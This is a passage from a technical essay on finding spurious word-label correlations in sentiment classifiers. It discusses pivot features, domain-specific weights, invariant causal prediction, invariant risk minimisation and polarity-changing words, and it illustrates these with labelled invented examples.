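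Mutual information also does not show whether a word is associated with positive or negative reviews. If the word in the invented example occurred in 40 positive and 160 negative reviews, its mutual information would still be 0.03 bits. A word that expresses praise in one domain and criticism in another would therefore look stable. A signed measure, such as the difference between the word's frequency in positive and negative reviews, avoids this problem.

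These statistics directly test whether a correlation recurs, unlike a comparison of one model on two datasets. They can't show that a particular classifier relies on the word, as Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment with film reviews illustrates.

### Pivot features

Researchers in domain adaptation sorted words by whether they work in more than one kind of text well before anyone used the idea to look for spurious words. Domain adaptation aims to adapt a model trained on one kind of text (the source domain) to another (the target domain), often without labels for the target.

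*Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) introduced pivot features, which occur frequently and behave similarly in both domains. The task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. A program trained on the Wall Street Journal wrongly labelled "signal" as an adjective in the phrase "normal signal transduction" from a biomedical abstract. Elsewhere in the biomedical texts, "signal" came before words like "required" and "from". In the newspaper, those words followed nouns such as "investment" and "buyouts", which suggests that "signal" is a noun too.

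To automate this, they used words that occurred more than 50 times in each domain as pivots. For each pivot, they trained a simple classifier that used the other features of a text to predict whether the pivot was present. This training requires no labels. Features that help predict the same pivots get similar values in a compact representation, which the final model uses alongside the original features. With all the newspaper training data, accuracy on biomedical text rose from 87.9 to 88.9 percent overall, and from 68.4 to 72.0 percent on words that had not occurred in training.

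*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) extended the method to sentiment in product reviews. As *DILBERT* (2021) describes it, a pivot in this version must be frequent in both domains and correlate with the label in the source domain. The second condition excludes words like "the", which is frequent everywhere but expresses no sentiment. For restaurant and film reviews, "excellent" would qualify as a pivot but "delicious" would not. If "delicious" often occurs near "excellent" in restaurant reviews, and "gripping" often does in film reviews, the method can still treat "delicious" and "gripping" as similar.

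Pivots resemble the words that score high on both datasets in a cross-dataset comparison, which therefore doesn't flag them. The two approaches differ in how they treat words that are useful in only one domain. Domain adaptation, the older approach, links such a word to its counterparts in other domains, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a word that may be a dataset-specific cue. The older approach suits "delicious" better because it expresses sentiment, and the newer one suits "Spielberg" better because it doesn't, but neither can distinguish these two kinds of word from the statistics alone.

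Pivot selection has the same limitation as running one model on two datasets, because it doesn't use labels from the target domain. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Word Representation Learning* (2015) notes that a pivot chosen from source labels may not express the same sentiment in the target domain. *Domain-Adaptive Text Classification with Structured Knowledge from Unlabeled Data* (2022) tries to reduce this problem by repeatedly updating each word's sentiment score during training. It uses the correct labels for source texts and the model's own predictions for unlabelled texts from both domains. In its examples, fewer of the resulting pivots were specific to the source domain. But predicted labels carry the risk described above for "patio", since a word that influences the predictions can then appear important because of those same predictions.

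Miller's experiments give some idea of how much target labels would improve accuracy if they were available for choosing pivots. He trained classifiers on one Amazon category and tested them on another, for all 12 source-target pairs of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. He chose the pivots with source labels in one version and target labels in the other, but trained the classifiers only on source labels in both. Average accuracy was 79.8 percent when he chose pivots with source labels and 82.1 percent when he used target labels. The largest gain was 7.6 points, from kitchen goods to DVDs. Between kitchen goods and electronics, target labels made the results slightly worse in both directions.

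These figures measure how well a classifier adapts, so they are only indirect evidence about finding spurious words. But they suggest that ignoring the reference labels does little harm for closely related categories and more for distant ones. If so, the comparison of kitchen and electronics reviews is more reliable than the comparison of SST-2 and Yelp.

### Shared and domain-specific weights

If labels are available for both domains, a model can learn during training which words work in both. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009; first appeared in 2007) does this by making three copies of every feature: a general copy, one for the source domain and one for the target domain. Each text activates the general copies and the copies for its own domain. An ordinary learning algorithm then gives each copy its own weight.

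*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) expresses the same method as a sum. A word's total weight is g + s in the source domain and g + t in the target domain, where g is its general weight and s and t are its domain-specific weights. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels g, so comparing the total weights gives the difference between the domain-specific weights, s − t.

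There are infinitely many ways to divide a total between its parts. The training procedure favours small weights, usually by adding a penalty for their squares, and this makes it cheaper to share a weight than to learn it twice. Suppose a word needs a total weight of a in one domain and b in the other. The sum g² + s² + t² is then smallest when g = (a + b) / 3. For invented values of a and b, this gives:

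| Word | Restaurant total | Film total | General part | Restaurant part | Film part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| burgers | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Real training balances this penalty against how well the model fits the labels, so the totals would not stay fixed as they do here. Even in this simple version, "burgers" gets a positive general weight although it does not predict sentiment in film reviews. The general part can therefore include words that are not genuine sentiment words, and the difference between the domain-specific parts is a better guide to which words are genuine.

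Daumé inspected the learned weights in a program that finds names of people, places and organisations in six kinds of text, including news, weblogs and telephone conversations. A preceding "the" was a good sign of a name mainly in broadcast conversations. He traced this to four phrases that were common there and rare elsewhere, including "the Pentagon" and "the Iraqi people". The cue worked because of what people happened to be discussing, which is close to what a search for spurious words is meant to find.

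Other domain-specific weights were reasonable. In text without capital letters, "bush" usually referred to the president, but in conversations people also used it for plants, so its weights differed there. Daumé wanted to improve accuracy, so he didn't need to separate accidental differences from real differences in meaning.

Daumé's method worked best when the domains clearly differed. It did poorly on eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied English texts. On these sections, a model trained only on the other domains beat one trained only on the target section. Daumé suspected that these domains were too similar for the extra weights to help.

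### More than two datasets

Wang and colleagues' diagram allows for additional datasets, but their formulas cover only two. The simplest extension is to take each word's score in the first dataset and subtract the average, highest or lowest of its scores in the reference datasets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first dataset contains restaurant reviews and the references are reviews of films, hotels and groceries.

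| Word | Restaurants | Films | Hotels | Groceries | Minus average | Minus highest | Minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| burgers | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| delicious | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Subtracting the highest reference score flags only words that matter much more for restaurants than in any reference dataset. "Delicious" isn't flagged because it also matters in grocery reviews, but a spurious word would also be missed if it mattered in just one reference dataset. Subtracting the lowest score flags words that matter for restaurants but are unimportant in even one reference dataset. Subtracting the average falls between the two, but the result depends on which datasets the analyst includes. For example, adding five more collections of film reviews would make "delicious"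 look more spurious without providing much new information.

Adding a reference dataset requires only unlabelled text and another run of the model if a single model is used, but labels and another round of training if each dataset has its own model. Daumé's method adds another copy of every feature for each new domain, so K domains need K + 1 copies.

More domains also make his general weights easier to interpret. If the totals are held fixed, the general part of a word's weight is the sum of its totals divided by K + 1. With six domains, a word with a total of 1.5 in every domain has a general part of 1.29 and a domain-specific part of 0.21 in each. A word with a total of 1.5 in one domain and zero in the other five has a general part of 0.21 and a domain-specific part of 1.29 in that one domain. With two domains, the general parts were much closer, at 1.0 and 0.5.

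## Why stability across datasets counts as evidence

An analyst who suspects a word of being spurious because its importance differs between two datasets relies on four premises:

1. Genuine words matter in every dataset for the task.
2. Spurious correlations differ from one dataset to the next.
3. The words occur often enough in both datasets for a fair comparison.
4. The importance score reflects how much the model relies on a word.

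If all four claims held without exception, a word that mattered in only one dataset would be spurious, and a word that mattered in both would be genuine. In practice, each has exceptions. Attention scores only partly reflect how much a model relies on a word, and many words are rare in one of the two datasets. We can examine the claims about genuine words and spurious correlations without a model, because they concern only the texts and their labels. They depend on how the probability of a positive label, given that a text contains a certain word, changes between datasets.

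### A toy grammar of restaurant reviews

With real reviews, nobody knows the process that produced the correlations. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein therefore invents a small grammar that generates sentences like "the pizza was delicious", each made of a dish, a linking verb and a description. The grammar first picks a dish and a sentiment with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
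|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. Half of all sentences are about pizza, so the probability of a positive label given "pizza" is (1 + α) / 2. At α = 0.6, this probability is 0.8. In a second dataset, whose reviewers slightly prefer sushi (α = −0.2), it is 0.4. "Pizza" is therefore a fairly good predictor of a positive label in the first dataset and a weak predictor of a negative label in the second.

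In both datasets, changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, never affects the label of any example. This is a formal version of the test that separated "Spielberg" from "delicious". It presupposes a causal model, which here makes the sentiment depend only on the verb and the description. The dish can therefore correlate strongly with the label without affecting it, and that correlation changes when the reviewers' tastes change. If both datasets came from pizza lovers with the same α, the correlation would be the same in both, and "pizza" would be a shared artefact.

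Genuine words are less stable than one might hope. In the grammar, the verb can be plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"). A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). This gives

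P(positive | positive adjective) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

which equals β if both probabilities are β. Suppose that reviewers in the first dataset seldom use negation (β = 0.9) and those in the second use it often (β = 0.6). The probability of a positive label given a positive adjective then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, although "delicious" means the same in both datasets and replacing it with "disappointing" still reverses every verdict.

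| Word | Probability of positive, first dataset | Second dataset | Odds, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Positive adjective | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Negated verb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With these values, the odds fall by a factor of six for both "pizza" and "delicious", so an analyst who compared log odds would find the two words equally suspicious. The only difference is that "pizza" changes from a sign of praise to a sign of complaint, while "delicious" remains a sign of praise. A reversal seems to be better evidence than a decline that a cue is spurious, at least for words that mean the same in both domains. A change of taste is enough to reverse the correlation for "pizza", but "delicious" would become a sign of complaint only if reviewers negated it more often than not.

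The negated verb is an extreme case of the problem with "not". It always flips the sentiment, but it does not correlate with the label in either dataset.

### What stability and instability imply

Neither inference is strictly valid, then, but stability is still evidence if genuine words are stable more often than spurious ones.

Wang and Culotta's film-review words, 90 of them spurious and 174 genuine, can give a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the genuine words and 20 percent of the spurious ones are stable across two datasets. About 89 percent of the stable words would then be genuine. Of the unstable words, 67 percent would be spurious, compared with 34 percent of the whole list. Instability would therefore be useful for finding spurious words, but a third of the unstable words would be genuine.

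Eisenstein expects a difference in stability because of a principle called sparse mechanism shift, which is that a complex causal system usually consists of fairly independent parts and a change of domain affects only a few of them. In language, he argues, the frequencies of words and constructions change more readily than basic facts such as which adjectives express praise. A different group of diners is enough to change α, but the meaning of "delicious" is much less likely to change.

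This seems right about meanings, but the comparison measures how strongly words go with labels. That depends partly on how often people negate the words, and β is a frequency just as α is. Choosing two very different datasets gives spurious correlations more opportunity to change, but the correlations of genuine words may therefore change more too.

### Whether all single-word correlations are spurious

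In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject the distinction between sentiment words and dataset-specific cues. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their ideal is a "competency problem", in which p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every feature xᵢ, so with two labels, knowing that a text contains a particular word would leave each label's probability at 0.5.

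Their main example is "amazing". They accept that film reviews containing the word are usually positive, but attribute this to how people happen to use it in film reviews. The word can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader would not judge a review's sentiment from that word alone.

To analyse how such correlations arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person collecting texts from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative text, the person discards the text with probability r and draws another. Among the collected texts that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is then

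1 / (2 − r)

which is 0.5 without bias, 0.67 at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 0.75. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't help, because it only measures the biased share more precisely. They don't offer this as a realistic account of how people think, only as an approximation of the result.

They also propose a statistical test for such correlations. With two equally common labels, a word fails if the share of one label among its n occurrences exceeds ½ + z / (2√n), where z depends on how strict the test is. At z = 5, roughly the value for a vocabulary of 28,000 words at their strict setting, the limit is 0.75 for a word that occurs 100 times and 0.525 for one that occurs 10,000 times. A common word in a large dataset can therefore count as an artefact because of a very slight imbalance. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the strongest artefacts of the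 "neutral" label were "for" and "to".

Models seem to learn even these slight imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model rated a label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probable, depending on the label, for words with strong statistical evidence of a link to it than for words with little such evidence. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points.

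Eisenstein accepts that context can reverse the effect of any word, but he rejects the idea that all single-word correlations have the same status. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both go with praise. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. In his model, the label is also counterfactually invariant to the dish but not to the adjective. Even in the toy grammar, α must be exactly 0 and both β₊ and β₋ exactly ½ for every word to be uncorrelated with the sentiment. A larger grammar would need many more such coincidences, so nearly every word in a real dataset will have some correlation with the label.

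A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in Eisenstein's sense, but correlation alone isn't enough. He concludes that picking out the harmful correlations takes domain knowledge, such as knowing that a film review's sentiment shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

The disagreement is largely about goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for a system that only has to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to it as a test of whether a machine understands language. A criterion that rejects both "amazing" and "Spielberg" doesn't much help someone decide which words to remove from a sentiment classifier. Comparing datasets does rank the two words differently, but the analyst still needs domain knowledge to choose datasets in which the accidental correlations are likely to differ.

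### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give a precise statistical form to the idea that causes can be identified by their stability. They consider data from several "environments", meaning different experimental conditions, places or times. They assume that a target variable depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, while everything else may change. The target's distribution given all its direct causes is therefore the same in every environment.

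The word "all" matters because, as Peters and colleagues warn, prediction from an incomplete set of causes may vary between environments. In the toy grammar, the verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment whatever the values of α and β, so the rule linking the pair to the label is stable. The link between the adjective alone and the label is not stable, as the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 shows. Cross-dataset comparison tests words one at a time, so the theory does not guarantee that a genuine sentiment word will look stable.

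Their own procedure tests sets of variables:

1. For every possible set of predictors, test whether one prediction rule, with the same distribution of errors, fits all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining set.

If the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5 percent of the time, then with probability of at least 95 percent every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes the test with at least that probability, and when it does, it must contain every reported variable, since a variable is reported only if it belongs to every set that passes.

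The guarantee covers only the variables that the procedure reports. A variable it leaves out may still be a cause that the data could not confirm. Cross-dataset comparison calls a word spurious when it fails to qualify as genuine. Applied to words, the theorem could not support that inference, though it could support calling a word genuine.

With only one environment, the procedure reports nothing. The empty set of predictors always passes because there is nothing to compare, and no variable belongs to the empty set. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes that are identifiable in principle. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that either of these conditions is enough to identify all of them:

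- For each predictor, there is an environment in which an intervention changes that predictor alone, in addition to one environment without interventions.
- There is just one further environment, in which random disturbances affect all the predictors at once.

For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right variable is enough to identify the causes. Comparing two collections of reviews is more like intervening on many variables at once than on one at a time, because many words change in frequency together. However, nobody designed the differences between the collections to be random or independent.

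Some changes don't help the procedure find causes. In one of their counterexamples, the target is the sum of two causes that partly offset each other. An experimenter fixes first one cause and then the other at its usual average. The target's distribution stays the same, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the procedure finds neither cause. The toy grammar has the same problem, because half of its sentences are positive whatever α and β are. The same would happen with any two sentiment datasets that are each half positive and half negative, as many are.

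Text is also difficult because the number of word sets doubles with each added word. Twenty words already give more than a million sets, so an analyst would first have to reduce the vocabulary drastically. The theory also assumes that the target arises in the same way in every dataset. If one dataset takes its labels from customers' star ratings and the other from annotators who read single sentences, the same words may lead to different labels.

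### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of variables doesn't work when the relevant features aren't given in advance, as with the shape of an animal in a photograph. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to learn such features during training. In their example, 80 percent of the cows in one collection of pictures stand on green pasture, compared with 90 percent in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both collections, but its strength differs, which suggests that a model should ignore it. Ordinary training pools the data and would still use grass as a cue for cows. Their method, IRM, instead searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment, which here means each collection of pictures.

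A small numerical example in the same paper shows how misleading two environments can be. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from X₂ alone gives a coefficient of σ² / (σ² + ½). In the two training environments, where σ² is 10 and 20, the second coefficient is 0.95 and 0.98. With limited, noisy data, an analyst could easily mistake these for the same number and consider X₂ stable. But in an environment with σ² = 0.1, the coefficient would be 0.17.

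Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across about d − r + d/r training environments carries over to all others, where d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent dimensions the representation keeps. With 100 features and 50 dimensions, that is 52 environments. They call this number pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

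The environments must also differ in ways that don't duplicate one another. Two random halves of one dataset don't meet this requirement, since they follow the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can produce real differences, but it may also create new spurious correlations.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that in a related linear model, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of changeable, non-causal features. Otherwise, it relies on some of those features, and a predictor that uses only such features can even do better on the training data than the correct one. Roughly speaking, several unstable features can be combined so that their changes cancel out. Two datasets would be enough for only one such dimension, and reviews contain thousands of names of people,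 products and places. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail unless the training environments nearly cover all the possible ones.

The practical version of IRM can fail even on a very small problem. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) used one genuine and one spurious feature, each with two possible values. In reviews, these could be an adjective and a dish. The genuine feature agrees with the label equally often in every environment, while the spurious one agrees with it often in both training environments but only 10 percent of the time in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error loss on the test environment, where lower is better and a predictor that always outputs zero gets 0.5.

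| Genuine feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees in training | Ordinary training | IRM as defined | Practical linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% and 80% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 80% and 75% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In the first case, both versions of IRM discard the spurious feature. In the second, the practical version keeps it and does worse than ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues show that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments. The harm in their second case is limited, though, because all three predictors give the same labels and differ only in confidence.

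These are mostly failures of methods that train a new predictor. Cross-dataset comparison only ranks words, and it examines each word separately, so combinations of spurious words whose changes cancel out can't mislead it. But it depends just as much on the variety of the data. Two datasets allow only one comparison in which an accidental correlation could change, and the coefficients of 0.95 and 0.98 show how small that change can be.

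### Evidence from dataset fingerprints

Some recent evidence on whether word-label correlations differ between datasets comes from a method for identifying which datasets a model was trained on. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-14M, on single datasets and on mixtures. They scored how closely the model's internal representation of each keyword matched each class, and used the full table of scores as the model's fingerprint.

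They worked with three groups of datasets: four collections of texts labelled for emotion, three of English texts labelled by the writer's native language, and five of medical abstracts. For each dataset, they trained one model on the whole group and one on the group without that dataset, then subtracted the second model's fingerprint from the first's. In every case, the difference resembled the missing dataset's fingerprint more than any other dataset's.

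In a more realistic test, they tried to tell whether a model's training data had included a given dataset, using only the fingerprints of the two. The AUC was 0.98 for emotion, 0.95 for the medical texts and 0.91 for native language. When they split the emotion datasets in half at random and trained a model on each half, both halves still matched their parent dataset best. The fingerprints therefore reflect stable properties of each collection, not the particular texts sampled.

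This fits the premise that spurious correlations differ between datasets, but supports it less strongly than it appears to. If a keyword was missing from the list extracted for a model, Gobeajă and colleagues set its scores to zero. On average, only about 15 to 20 percent of the keywords overlapped between two datasets, so a fingerprint may partly record which words a dataset contains, regardless of their association with labels. They argue that the zeros weaken the signal, and native language, which had the lowest overlap, did have the lowest AUC, but three groups are too few to settle the point. They also created the five medical datasets by dividing one collection into clusters by topic, so differences in content were likely from the start.

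A more basic limitation is that the fingerprints mix genuine and spurious correlations. Gobeajă and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to spurious correlations, but emotion datasets could also differ because one contains more negation or uses different emotional words. A direct test would take words that people have already marked as genuine or spurious and measure how much the correlations of each kind change between datasets.

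## When genuine sentiment words are flagged as spurious

Cross-dataset comparison can wrongly flag a genuine sentiment word as spurious for two reasons. Writers in the reference domain may hardly use the word, as with "delicious" in film reviews, so the analyst lacks evidence about it. Or they may use it with the opposite sentiment because the domains really do differ. For example, "cold" is praise for a fridge but a complaint about soup.

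### Absent words and unimportant words

A low score on the reference dataset can mean that a word occurred there often without affecting the label, or that it rarely occurred there. Only the first is good evidence that the word is spurious. In the invented example below, an analyst compares how often reviews containing a word are positive. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true shares consistent with the film data.

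| Word | Positive share, restaurants | Occurrences in film reviews | Positive share, films | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| family | 0.75 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| delicious | 0.90 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| burgers | 0.80 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

"Family" goes with praise in restaurant reviews, perhaps because diners like family-run places, but 400 occurrences are enough to show that it doesn't in film reviews. For "delicious" and "burgers", the intervals are so wide that either word could be just as positive in film reviews as in restaurant reviews. Yet the penalty for rare words can rank these two as the most likely to be spurious, even though there is the least evidence against them.

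A simple safeguard is to compare only words that occur often enough in both datasets and list the rest as untested. For a share near 0.5, it takes about 24 occurrences to narrow the interval to ±0.2 and about 96 to narrow it to ±0.1. However, the untested list would include many of the names and products the analyst most wants to check.

A word's absence from the reference dataset is still weak evidence that it is spurious, because names and products are probably tied more closely to one subject than opinion words are. Suppose that 60 percent of spurious words and 30 percent of genuine ones are missing from the reference dataset. If 34 percent of words are spurious, as in Wang and Culotta's list of film words, then 51 percent of the missing words would be spurious. That would justify checking the missing words, but not removing them all.

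### Choosing a closer reference dataset

The number of genuine words wrongly flagged as spurious depends on how different the two domains are. Wang and colleagues give "ambitious" as an example of a genuine word from film reviews. It is unlikely to occur in reviews of saucepans, but book reviewers use it much as film critics do, so comparing film reviews with book reviews should give it a high score in both datasets.

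A closer reference dataset also makes accidental correlations more likely to recur. A second collection of film reviews would mention Spielberg far more often than a collection of book reviews would. If the reviewers in the second film collection also liked his films, his name would be mistaken for a genuine sentiment word. The best reference dataset would use the same opinion words as the first but mention different people, products and events. Reviews of the same kind of product from another decade or country might come close, although word meanings can differ there too.

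Using several reference datasets, some more similar to the original dataset than others, avoids the need to find a single ideal one, but a word missing from all of them remains untested.

### Words that change polarity

Some words express sentiment in both domains but in opposite directions, which is a polarity change. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, measured how common this is with a method called SentProp, which needs no labelled texts:

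1. Represent each word by a vector based on the words that occur near it in one community's texts.
2. Link each word to the words with the most similar vectors.
3. Start random walks along these links from ten positive seed words, such as "love" and "awesome", and from ten negative ones, such as "hate" and "terrible".
4. Calculate p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻), where p⁺ and p⁻ measure how often the walks from the positive and negative seeds reach the word.

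A word that the positive walks reach three times as often as the negative walks scores 0.75. Hamilton and colleagues standardised the scores within each community. They also repeated the calculation 50 times with seven of the ten positive seeds and seven of the ten negative seeds, to see how much a score depended on the choice of seeds.

They applied the method to comments from 2014 in the 250 largest communities on Reddit, a discussion site. In a community about sports, "soft" was negative and "crazy" and "insane" were not. In TwoXChromosomes, a community about women's perspectives, "crazy" and "insane" were negative and "soft" was not. They also compared the scores of the most strongly positive or negative words across 1,000 random pairs of communities with enough shared vocabulary. Many pairs had very low correlations.

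The correlation between communities seemed to depend more on shared subject matter than on shared opinions. TwoXChromosomes had a correlation of 0.41 with the sports community but 0.58 with TheRedPill, a male-empowerment community with which it was often in conflict. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a reference dataset on a related subject is useful even if its writers disagree with those of the first dataset.

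Polarity also changes over time. Hamilton and colleagues found that over 150 years of American English, more than 5 percent of sentiment words switched between positive and negative, and more than 25 percent of all words changed label, counting moves to or from neutral. "Terrific" was once strongly negative, and "pathetic" used to be closer in meaning to "passionate".

The 25 percent figure is probably too high. Hamilton and colleagues tested SentProp on a modern part of the same historical collection. It separated positive from negative words well (AUC 0.84), but scored only 53 out of 100 on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy, when it also had to identify neutral words. Some of the apparent changes are therefore likely to be labelling errors in one period or the other, even though the researchers averaged scores over several decades. The figure for complete reversals should be more reliable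 because it depends less on where the neutral range begins.

SentProp also can't distinguish genuine sentiment words from spurious ones. For example, it scored "animal" as positive in TwoXChromosomes and negative in the sports community, though the word doesn't usually express an opinion. A word can get a positive score just because it appears in the same contexts as positive words.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, looked for polarity changes more directly, by searching a general dictionary of 6,789 positive and negative words for those with the opposite polarity in a particular domain. For example, "crush" is negative in the dictionary but can be positive in a blender review, because a good blender can crush ice.

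Their method estimates a word's polarity partly from how writers join it to other words. "Efficient and quiet" suggests that the two adjectives have the same polarity, and "powerful but noisy" suggests that they don't. Each word starts with a probability of being positive: 0.7 if the dictionary lists it as positive, 0.3 if negative and 0.5 if it isn't listed. An "and" between two words makes it 70 percent likely that they share a polarity, and a "but" makes it 30 percent likely. "Or", "although" and adjacency alone count as weaker evidence. An algorithm then repeatedly updates each word's probability using those of the words linked to it, until the probabilities stop changing.

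The word "cold" starts with a 0.3 probability of being positive. If "and" links it to a positive word that has no other links, the evidence from that word favours "positive" by 0.58 to 0.42 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 against 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). One such link raises the probability for "cold" to 0.37, and three raise it to 0.53, which is enough to reverse the dictionary's label.

Two experts checked the 20 highest-ranked words in each of four domains. They confirmed that 12 words changed sentiment for fridges, 15 for blenders, 12 for washing machines and 15 for films. A version of SentProp adapted to the task found only three to six. The confirmed changes included "cold" and "frozen" for fridges, and "delay" for washing machines, where a delayed start is a useful feature.

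Wang, Lv and colleagues then classified 925 sentences by adding up the dictionary scores of their words. Correcting the polarity of the detected words raised average accuracy from 61.35 to 79.33 percent. Every sentence contained at least one word that one of the tested methods had detected, so the gain on ordinary reviews would be much smaller.

A word's polarity can also vary within one domain. Wang and Culotta give the example of "joke", which is positive when someone tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". Averaging over a dataset hides this variation, and the average can change because one use becomes more common.

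### Signed and unsigned comparisons

Whether a comparison flags genuine sentiment words as spurious depends on how it treats the sign of the importance score. Suppose an analyst trains one logistic regression on fridge reviews and another on restaurant reviews. The weights below are invented. The last two columns subtract the restaurant weight from the fridge weight, first using the signed weights and then their absolute values.

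| Word | Fridge weight | Restaurant weight | Signed difference | Unsigned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| drawers | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| cold | 1.0 | −1.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| husband | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

When the comparison uses signs, "cold" looks more likely to be spurious than any other word, including "drawers", which is spurious. Without signs, "cold" looks about as stable as "great", because it matters in both domains. Ignoring signs therefore avoids wrongly flagging "cold", but it also misses "husband", a spurious word that happens to go with praise in one dataset and complaints in the other.

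In the toy grammar of restaurant reviews, a reversed correlation was better evidence than a weakened one that a word was spurious. That assumed that words keep their meaning, which "cold" does not. It seems best to calculate both differences and list the words with reversed signs separately, so that a person can check whether each one expresses an opinion, since a difference in weights can't show that.

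Wang and colleagues' published formulas don't fully support either comparison, because a word with a negative average gets no score. If "cold" had a positive average on fridge reviews and a negative one on restaurant reviews, it would have a score only for fridge reviews. An analyst who replaced the missing score with zero would treat "cold" like a word that never occurs in restaurant reviews.

How to handle "cold" depends on the classifier's purpose. The word is useful if the classifier will be used only on fridge reviews. If it will also be used on restaurant reviews, the positive weight will cause errors there, even though "cold" is a genuine sentiment word. Giving the word a separate weight in each domain, as in Daumé's method, would work better than removing it.

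### The synonym test

Wang and colleagues added a second stage to their method to rescue domain-specific genuine words such as "ambitious". They call it knowledge-aware perturbation, and it amounts to a synonym test. It takes each suspect in turn:

1. Collect near-synonyms of the word. Some come from word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Others come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia.
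2. Take the texts that contain the word and make a copy of each with every synonym substituted in turn.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the original texts and on the copies.
4. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold δ, remove the word from the list of suspects.

The test assumes that a model that has learned what "delicious" means to a reviewer will respond the same way to "tasty". If the model has instead picked up an accidental link between "burgers" and praise, a word with nearly the same meaning may lack that link, in which case accuracy will change. A small change therefore counts as evidence that the word is genuine.

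Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments partly support this idea, although they rewrote texts with a language model instead of swapping single words. Rewriting film reviews without certain sentiment words barely changed BERT's predictions. In natural language inference, they removed cues such as negation while preserving the relation between the sentences, and found that BERT depended on nine of the ten cues they tested. So a model's predictions can stay nearly constant when genuine wording changes but shift when a shortcut is removed, as the synonym test requires.

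But the test checks only indirectly whether a word is genuine, by checking whether the model treats the word and its substitutes alike, so the result also depends on the substitutes. The invented figures below show the four possible outcomes with a threshold of five percentage points.

| Word | Substitute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | tasty | 95% | 94% | Removed from the suspects, correctly |
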